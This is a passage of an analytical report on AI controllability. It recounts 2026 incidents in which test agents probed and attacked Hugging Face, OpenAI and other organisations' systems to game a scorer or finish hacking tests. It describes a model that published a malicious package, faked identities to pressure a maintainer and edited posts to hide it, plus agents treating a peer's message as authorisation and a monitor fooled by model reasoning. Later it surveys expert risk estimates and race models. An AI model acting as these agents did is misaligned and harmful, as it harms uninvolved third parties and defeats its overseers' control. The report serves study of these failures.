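Many of the agents had impossible tasks and tried to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. Within hours they worked out what the flags were, but they inferred from what they had read about the test online that the scorer would also check whether they had found the flag in the intended way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had found the flags and they could have submitted them at the start.

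The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took a limited amount of private data. From 13 to 19 July, agents also attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs of trouble. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) begins in May, when agents in training first left messages for each other and reached the internet. One of the company's teams saw some of this late that month. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the people who dealt with it did not understand the significance of the messages. They rebuilt the affected service, which happened to wipe the message board, and testing resumed. The agents had a new board by 8 July. OpenAI noticed nothing more until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's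 announcement, when the break-in on its own network set off the alarm.

Some agents read the board, reasoned that the attack was unethical and left, and a few took destructive action to stop others from moving private data. Another agent paused because it reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, but when a fellow agent sent it the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline, it treated the message as authorisation. Safety training had evidently taught these models some limits, but for one of them, a message from another agent was enough to override those limits.

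OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew about them, so this was not a full loss of control. But it did not know about them for eleven days after the new board appeared, and this kind of failure is the reason for Aguirre's requirement of comprehension. The attack had died down when many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, a week before OpenAI's alarm. METR could not establish why they ended then.

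METR's account has limits. OpenAI chose the dates the account covered and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI and the company's own investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR reports that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where its text notes otherwise. METR also says that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about what to write.

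### Four break-ins by Anthropic's models

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had broken into real systems at three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

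A contractor, Irregular, had built all the tests. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them with access. A further search in August found a fourth incident.

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Over four runs it took passwords and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It recognised in every run that the company was real, and it never stopped for that reason.
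- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
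- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems in January, after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the others but does not consider it more severe.

After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had believed that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It withdrew that description in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the preceding history were much more likely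 to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

One of Anthropic's reasons for "cautious optimism" in July was that the research model had stopped on its own. But when the researchers reran that transcript, the model kept attacking most of the time, so its good behaviour may have been luck. Anthropic had published its first account a week after it began looking, and the account was too favourable to the models on both points. Other companies' first accounts of their own incidents probably deserve caution too. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents as well.

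### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's simulated tests of Astra came after a real incident in its own laboratory. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a machine on which AI agents were attempting a hacking challenge, and the staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* reviews all 122 runs, which involved seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet.

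| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. When someone confronted it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. An agent also posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

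AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it judged that in several cases only an alert person had prevented harm. It had never instructed the agents to deceive anyone. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going out of bounds. The faulty prompt does not explain all the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed.

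Neither these figures nor the attack on Hugging Face is a good way to rank Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic looks much worse on the figures, while the attack suggests the opposite. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters, and one sustained effort by a single agent produced most of the 19 actions. The runs were also not independent, because some agents built on what others had left. The two incidents do show that both companies have trained models that will attack strangers to finish a test.

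Other developers may have the same problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. A company that has disclosed no incidents may not have looked for them. Anthropic's models had been breaking into other people's systems since January, but the company found out only because a competitor's announcement prompted it to check.

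### Safeguards that were switched off

In each case somebody eventually noticed, but often late, and it was not always the company responsible.

| Incident | When it began | Who noticed first | When the developer or tester found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face | 19–20 July |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April, for the earliest | Anthropic, searching old transcripts | 23–24 July |
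| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Anthropic, in a later search | August |
| AISI's challenge | 25 July | AISI's general security monitoring | 28 July |

All of these models were running without some of the protections the companies put on the models their customers use. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's reasoning, but it did not run them on this test. It estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran the ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the company's first three incidents.

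These findings support partial safety. The companies already had measures that would probably have prevented most of the damage, but they failed to use them. However, the companies made these estimates themselves, after studying the incidents, when it was easier to know what to look for. One of Anthropic's newer monitors also failed on the worst case. It read Mythos 5's reasoning, accepted the argument that everything was simulated, and raised no alarm.

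The missing safeguards were also partly intentional. To find out what a model can do at its most dangerous, testers have to remove the filters that would block that behavior, and they have to do this before release. A builder that follows this practice will therefore run each new system with the fewest protections when it understands the system least. Both companies have since added better sandboxes and live monitoring, which reduce the risk. But with a system capable of irreparable harm, even the first such test would have to be safe.

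### What the companies did afterwards

OpenAI locked away the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the research model that had driven the attack. In August it paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks) for two weeks on the models it meant to release. OpenAI later said that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, two days after it published its report on the incident.

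A broader pause followed in September, when the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models and would resume only when it was confident of having additional safeguards. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were out. Parts of the September pause may still have been in place, but they did not stop OpenAI from releasing a newer Astra within three months.

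Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reported that outside testers had started again under stricter rules. They must now confirm that a challenge has a solution, tell the model what is out of bounds and watch each run as it happens. The company had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some of it was still on hold.

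These pauses set the companies back, and no law required them. They are evidence that companies can pause despite competition. But they were short and mostly came after the damage, and responding well to an accident doesn't show that a company would stop before one.

Earlier, in February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was learning to fool its training process. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of the tasks. It also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The company admits that its checks still let problems through. Reviewers sometimes dismissed a correct warning as a false alarm, and in some training runs the company had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a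 model to hide what it is thinking.

To find out what this work had achieved, Anthropic trained a model without it. The researchers used 80 real training tasks on which a model could cheat, then tested the model in simulations of incidents like those of the summer. It broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated outside companies and tampered with its own rewards. None of the released models Anthropic tested in the same simulations behaved as badly. This experiment is better evidence than the incidents are that a builder's care matters, because the researchers could compare the same model before and after the bad training. But it is one company's test of its own methods, on models far below superintelligence.

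When Anthropic recreated Mythos 5's situation, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did better, taking a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that nothing around them was real, but Mythos 5 had made the same statement when it was false.

### How an outside panel grades the companies

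The Future of Life Institute, where Aguirre works, publishes the *AI Safety Index*, a comparison of AI companies, twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gave nine companies letter grades based on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The reviewers drew on public documents and a voluntary survey of the companies. The existential safety grades bear most directly on superintelligence.

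| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Existential safety is the weakest area across the industry. The reviewers acknowledged some constructive attempts, including Google DeepMind's commitments on monitoring and Meta's provisions on loss of control, but judged these efforts "entirely inadequate". They were also sceptical of two methods that companies rely on heavily, reading a model's written reasoning and examining its internal workings, because detecting a problem does not prevent it. In May, for example, one of OpenAI's teams detected the early signs of the attack on Hugging Face, but this did not prevent the attack.

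The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign of the voluntary system eroding before governments have replaced it. Two of the four did pause parts of their work within weeks, in July and August, but they decided for themselves when to stop. With a promise in place, outsiders would have known in advance when a company would do so.

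The grades are a rough guide. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a company that publishes a lot scores higher than an equally careful one that publishes little. None of the incidents was public when the Index came out, and several had not yet happened, so the reviewers could not consider them. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, and a panel with a different outlook might have graded more generously. The order of the companies and the gap between Anthropic's B- on current harms and its D+ on existential safety would be harder to explain away.

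### How much the builders differ

The similarities between the incidents suggest that the companies lack a method for controlling their models and were not just unlucky. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, a model with a very hard or impossible task kept going until it attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's checks before release did not show that its models were misaligned to this degree, and afterwards it could not find a single root cause. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised messages became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, and that training had reinforced some of the cheating. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that AI engineers have no manual, and that was certainly true at these two companies, which had the highest grades in the Index.

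Yet companies' models differ widely. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a public tracker, launched by Gray Swan on 1 December, that compares models on 17 safety tests. One test measures how often a model cheats to get a good score, the same behaviour that led to the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The ranking changes with the test. Two other Google models did best at resisting instructions hidden in web pages and files. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against the better of the two and 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia.

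Some developers are noticeably more careful than others, and that care makes a difference to current models. A company that wants to deploy an AI agent next month therefore has good reason to choose one developer over another. But the argument that it doesn't matter who builds advanced AI is about far more capable systems, and in that area the Index's grades ranged only from F to D+.

Even the lowest of these rates, 0.8%, would mean 80 cheating agents in every 10,000, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym in July. That rate comes from only 25 scenarios and may be too high or too low for other tasks, but it took far fewer than 80 agents to start the July attack. One agent that was stuck on an impossible task set up the main message board and asked for help, and more than 50 others joined it within a few hours.

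## What experts and the public believe about controllability

No expert has seen people keep or lose control of a superintelligence, so those who give odds are guessing, and some admit it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop deep learning, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

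In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, gives two reasons for asking their views. First, people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. That would be reassuring if it were true, but her surveys show that it isn't. Second, governments have to act on some guess about the future, even if it is unstated. She doesn't claim the forecasts are reliable. Surveys are more useful for finding out where informed people disagree, and sometimes why.

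### A tool or an agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed experts about the reasons for their views. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5 and said how well they knew eight technical terms. Then they read a short text and rated the statements again.

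The answers formed two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool and tend to believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. People in the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control without anyone intending it.

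| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
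| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The three professions differ little on whether an advanced AI will try to preserve itself, but they differ a lot on whether people could switch it off anyway, which is close to a disagreement about premise 2. Views on the off switch also correlate with views on policy. Respondents who wanted AGI soon gave the off-switch statement an average of 3.4, and those who never wanted it gave 1.8. The safety researchers' averages come from about ten people at most, so their exact values mean little.

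Many of the experts Field surveyed did not know the basic ideas of AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the idea that a system with almost any goal will try to stay switched on, because it can't achieve the goal otherwise. Field also asked about scalable oversight, or ways to supervise an AI that is becoming more capable than its supervisors. Of the experts who knew that term well, 15% thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

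Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. This may be true of some sceptics, but his data are weak evidence for it. Only about 25 people knew scalable oversight well, so 15% of that group is about four people. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, so their worry may have come before their knowledge. When Field gave people five minutes of reading, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, their opinions barely changed. That much reading doesn't make someone familiar with a field, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics just need to hear the arguments.

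Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) later interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The researchers broadly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding and mathematics until they could develop AI on their own, but their predictions diverged after that.

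### Ten percent, up from five

AI Impacts, Grace's research group, ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, describes the results.

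The main question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 2023 figures below are mostly from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

| | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median probability | 5% | 10% |
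| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share giving at least a 10% chance | 38% to 51%, depending on the question | 51%, all versions together |

The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points, so the doubling doesn't mean that researchers became twice as worried. Most people answer in round numbers, and a few changed answers can move the median from 5% to 10% when the middle of the group lies between the two.

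The spread of estimates is more informative. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more. 72% of them wanted more research on AI safety, so he exaggerates when he concludes that "the field can't agree on anything". But they split almost evenly on how fast AI should develop. Asked which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. A person who puts the risk at 10% may still want to go faster, for example to get new medicines sooner.

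These answers are nearly two years old and came well before the incidents of 2026. In October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, as described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, apparently in the same survey. These results might reflect a shift in opinion since 2024, but 103 people's answers to a different question aren't enough to establish one.

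### What they were asked, and who answered

In 2022, AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and asked others how likely a failure to control AI was to cause the same outcome. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports median answers of 5% and 10%, respectively. Nobody could consistently give both answers, because a failure of control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. Grace suspects the gap arose because different people answered the two questions and both groups were near the boundary between 5% and 10%. Mentioning control may also have raised the estimates by bringing a vivid scenario to mind. Either way, a difference between 5% and 10% in these surveys is too small to base much on.

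Wording has a much larger effect on forecasts of timing. In the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, they answered 2098.

Surveys give a different impression when they ask an open question. In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers cited by Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes researchers' worries as more immediate and varied than talk of extinction suggests. Even if researchers worry more about other problems, they may still accept that AI could pose an existential risk.

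The most serious objection to the AI Impacts survey is that most people invited to take it didn't answer. One reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that unconcerned researchers had never opened the survey. In the 2024 round, about 10% of those invited replied, and about half of them put the risk at 10% or more. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the people who didn't reply would have put the risk that high, to about 95%, if all of them would have.

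AI Impacts has good evidence that the truth isn't near the lower end of the range. The invitation to its 2023 survey mentioned only "the future of AI progress", it paid participants, and about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. Researchers who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else. So the 2023 result did not come from people who were already strongly worried. But the response rate fell from 15% to 10% in the next round, and nobody knows what the 90% who didn't respond think.

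A self-selected group can give very different answers. Before a public event at Harvard on AI existential risk, the audience answered almost the same question, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40% and 60%.

The AI Impacts sample also probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, who have seen the newest systems, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he has heard from more of these people than most of us have, but this is still one person's impression rather than a survey of them.

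### Ten percent of what?

Well-known researchers disagree even more widely than the survey respondents. Klainerman (2026) collects several recent estimates in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, and Field cites the two extremes.

| Person | Estimate | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer | Under 1% | None given | Existential catastrophe |
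| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Ten years | AI kills all humans |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None given | Human extinction |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Three years | Human extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99% | None given | Existential catastrophe |

These figures are answers to different questions. Williams's estimate assumes that nobody slows down, while Hubinger's presumably includes the chance that somebody does. Hubinger was talking about future systems, and he considers the risk from current models low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Even one person's estimates can vary. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts Hinton's at about 50%, far above the 10% within a decade that he later called reasonable, though the 50% figure covers a longer period, which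 may explain part of the gap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard way to calculate such a number and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation.

Some 10% estimates are for outcomes far less severe than human extinction. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a report in which more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years without more safeguards. But the report's definition of catastrophic harm included $100 billion in losses, even if nobody died.

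None of these numbers directly measures a belief about controllability. A person's estimate of the risk from superintelligence combines at least three others:

*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(somebody builds it) × *P*(they lose control, if built) × *P*(catastrophe, if they lose control).

A survey that asks only for a final probability can record people as agreeing when they disagree about the argument behind it. Suppose three people all answer 10%, each multiplying the probabilities that someone builds a superintelligence, that the builder loses control of it, and that everyone then dies. Ana is certain that nobody could control it and that everyone would die, but she thinks governments will probably ban it (0.1 × 1 × 1). Ben is certain that somebody will build it but thinks the builder will probably keep control (1 × 0.1 × 1). Carla is certain that people will build it and lose control, but she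 expects it to treat them well (1 × 1 × 0.1). Ana completely accepts the builder-irrelevance argument, Ben rejects premise 2, and Carla doubts premise 3.

This matters for policy, because Ana's risk is low only if the ban happens. One of Hanania's readers similarly argues that some optimistic forecasts probably assume governments will step in, so nobody can use those forecasts to show that governments don't need to.

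In September 2026, Paul Christiano said he now sees "meaningful risk" that people will very soon lose control of AI permanently, with catastrophic results (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He did not put a number on the risk in that remark.

### What the public thinks

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, released a national US poll with the Statement on Superintelligence. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), reports that 64% of respondents wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agree that people can do it safely and keep control. Only 5% supported the status quo, which the announcement calls "unregulated development". The exact questions and the sample size are left to the full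 results.

The wording matters because few people will say they favour something described as unregulated. The poll doesn't support the claim by Max Tegmark, the institute's president, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", because the 95% who didn't choose the status quo must include anyone who had no opinion or who wanted regulation but no ban. The 64% figure is more meaningful, though it comes from an organisation that wanted a high number.

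YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults in October 2025 for Yahoo News, a news outlet with less at stake. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought the same about AI destroying humanity. So at least 10% thought a loss of control likely but not the destruction of humanity, which is roughly Carla's view. The poll supports the institute's claim that the public is worried, but not its claim about what the public wants done. Among those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

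NDTV reports that in a survey by the AI Policy Institute, 83% of Americans wanted to regulate AI or slow it down, and 65% thought American companies should pace development even if China did not agree to do the same. The 83% combines two different policies, since a person can favour safety rules without wanting any delay.

The public is much less optimistic than experts about AI in general. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited in Portfolio, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. Public opinion is evidence about which policies people would accept, but it is very weak evidence about whether a superintelligence can be controlled, because few of the people polled have studied the question.

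### What would count as a consensus

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable. Determining whether that consensus exists requires deciding which experts to ask, what to ask them, and what share of them must agree.

Whether the December 2024 survey shows a consensus depends on the risk threshold. If a consensus requires three-quarters of researchers to put the risk at 1% or less, there was none, because only about a quarter did. At least three-quarters put it at 25% or less, but few supporters of the statement would accept that as grounds for going ahead. Requiring unanimity would not work either, because Yampolskiy, who thinks control is impossible, could block development forever.

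Choosing the experts is just as difficult. Safety researchers know the arguments best, but many chose the field because they were already worried. Researchers at AI companies know the systems best, but their salaries depend on building them. Most academics have neither problem, but many in Field's sample barely knew what scalable oversight was. A broader definition of expert would bring in people who may know more about policy than technology. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, accepted people with two years in a relevant role, such as one at a policy think tank or a government AI agency.

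Agreement is also weaker evidence when people have copied their views from one another. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The median was 10%, and 90% of the models' answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the experts'. The models had probably absorbed the published surveys in training and may have been repeating them, so their agreement is less impressive than it would be among 241 people who had studied the problem independently. Human experts read the same books and listen to the same few famous people, so some of their agreement could also come from repeating shared sources.

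The question would have to be much more specific than the ones in current surveys. Whether superintelligence is safe depends on the system, just as whether a bridge is safe depends on the bridge. The question should therefore describe one system and its safeguards, and ask for the chance that its operators become unable to stop it within a year. That would exclude the chance that nobody builds it and would distinguish Ana from Ben. But few of the 20,000 researchers AI Impacts writes to could answer, because they would need to have seen the system's design and test results. Most people with that access currently work for the company that wants to build the system.

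## What models of racing and delay imply about waiting

A company might agree that nobody should build superintelligence yet, but worry that a less careful rival will build it if the company stops. Models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when that worry justifies going ahead. Nobody has measured most of the numbers these models need, so they are better at showing which numbers matter than at giving answers.

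### Stopping while a rival carries on

In the earlier example of two builders, A had a 0.2 chance of keeping control and B had a 0.1 chance. A building was worth 20 to the world, B building was worth 4, and not building was worth 50. Both should stay out if both can. But suppose that B builds with probability *q* after A stops. Stopping is then worth

(1 − *q*) × 50 + *q* × 4 = 50 − 46*q*.

Building is worth 20, so A should build only if *q* is greater than 30/46, or about 0.65. If A thinks B has a 50% chance of going ahead, stopping is worth 27, so A should still stop.

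In the table, A is always twice as likely as B to keep control, but control becomes less likely for both in each row.

| Chance of control, A and B | Value if A builds | Value if B builds | A should build only if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 40 | 8 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 20 | 4 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 and 0.05 | 10 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 and 0.005 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.98 |

The break-even rises towards 1 because A has less to offer. Altman put *q* close to 1 when he wrote to Musk in 2015 that almost certainly nobody could stop AI. A value that high can justify building in the top row, but in the bottom row A should stay out even if it is 95% sure that B will build. So for anyone who thinks control is nearly hopeless, a reckless rival doesn't justify building unless that rival is almost certain to succeed in building.

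This calculation assumes that B will not build once A has, though B might build a second system a year later and add its own risk. It also assumes that A's decision has no effect on *q*. If B is racing only because A is, A can lower *q* by stopping.

B also makes this calculation, using its own values. Suppose B values a system it controls at 100 and one that A controls at only 40. B should then build only if it is at least 95% sure that A will. But if each is certain that the other will build, both build, and both expect a worse result than the 50 they would have had if both had stayed out.

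### How racing wears down safety

So far we have assumed that each builder's chance of controlling its AI is fixed. But builders in a race may lower it by neglecting safety precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety they would give up.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a working AI, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

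Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now less safe, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*),

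or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. At this level, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its choice alone.

The table shows the chance of disaster that follows from the model's formulas when µ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
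| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more hostility both make the race more dangerous. So does more knowledge of the teams' capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of hostility, *e*, so a leader with a rival right behind it takes almost no precautions. AI companies publish their test results, which puts them closer to the right-hand column than the left.

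A larger µ means that skill matters more than skimping on safety, and it always lowers the risk. If µ is large and each team knows only its own skill, extra teams can even make the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them. They see some value in secrecy about progress, but admit that it can make trust harder to build. A government that wants to know whether a rival has paused needs information about the rival's progress, and that same information makes an unrestrained race worse.

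Their model also assumes that any team can make its project completely safe by going slowly enough. Amodei's view is close to this, but MIRI's is very different. If the safest possible project had a 3% chance of success, racing could raise the chance of disaster only from 97% to 100%.

### When both sides would rather stop

People who think a race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. The first number in each cell is what the United States gets, and the second is what China gets.

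| Prisoner's dilemma | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **US races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States gets more by racing whether China waits (12 instead of 10) or races (1 instead of 0). The same is true for China, so both race and each gets 1, though each would have gotten 10 if both had waited.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead:

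| Trust dilemma | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only difference is that a country racing alone now gets 2 instead of 12. Each country does best by matching the other, so neither gains by switching alone, whether both have stopped or both are racing.

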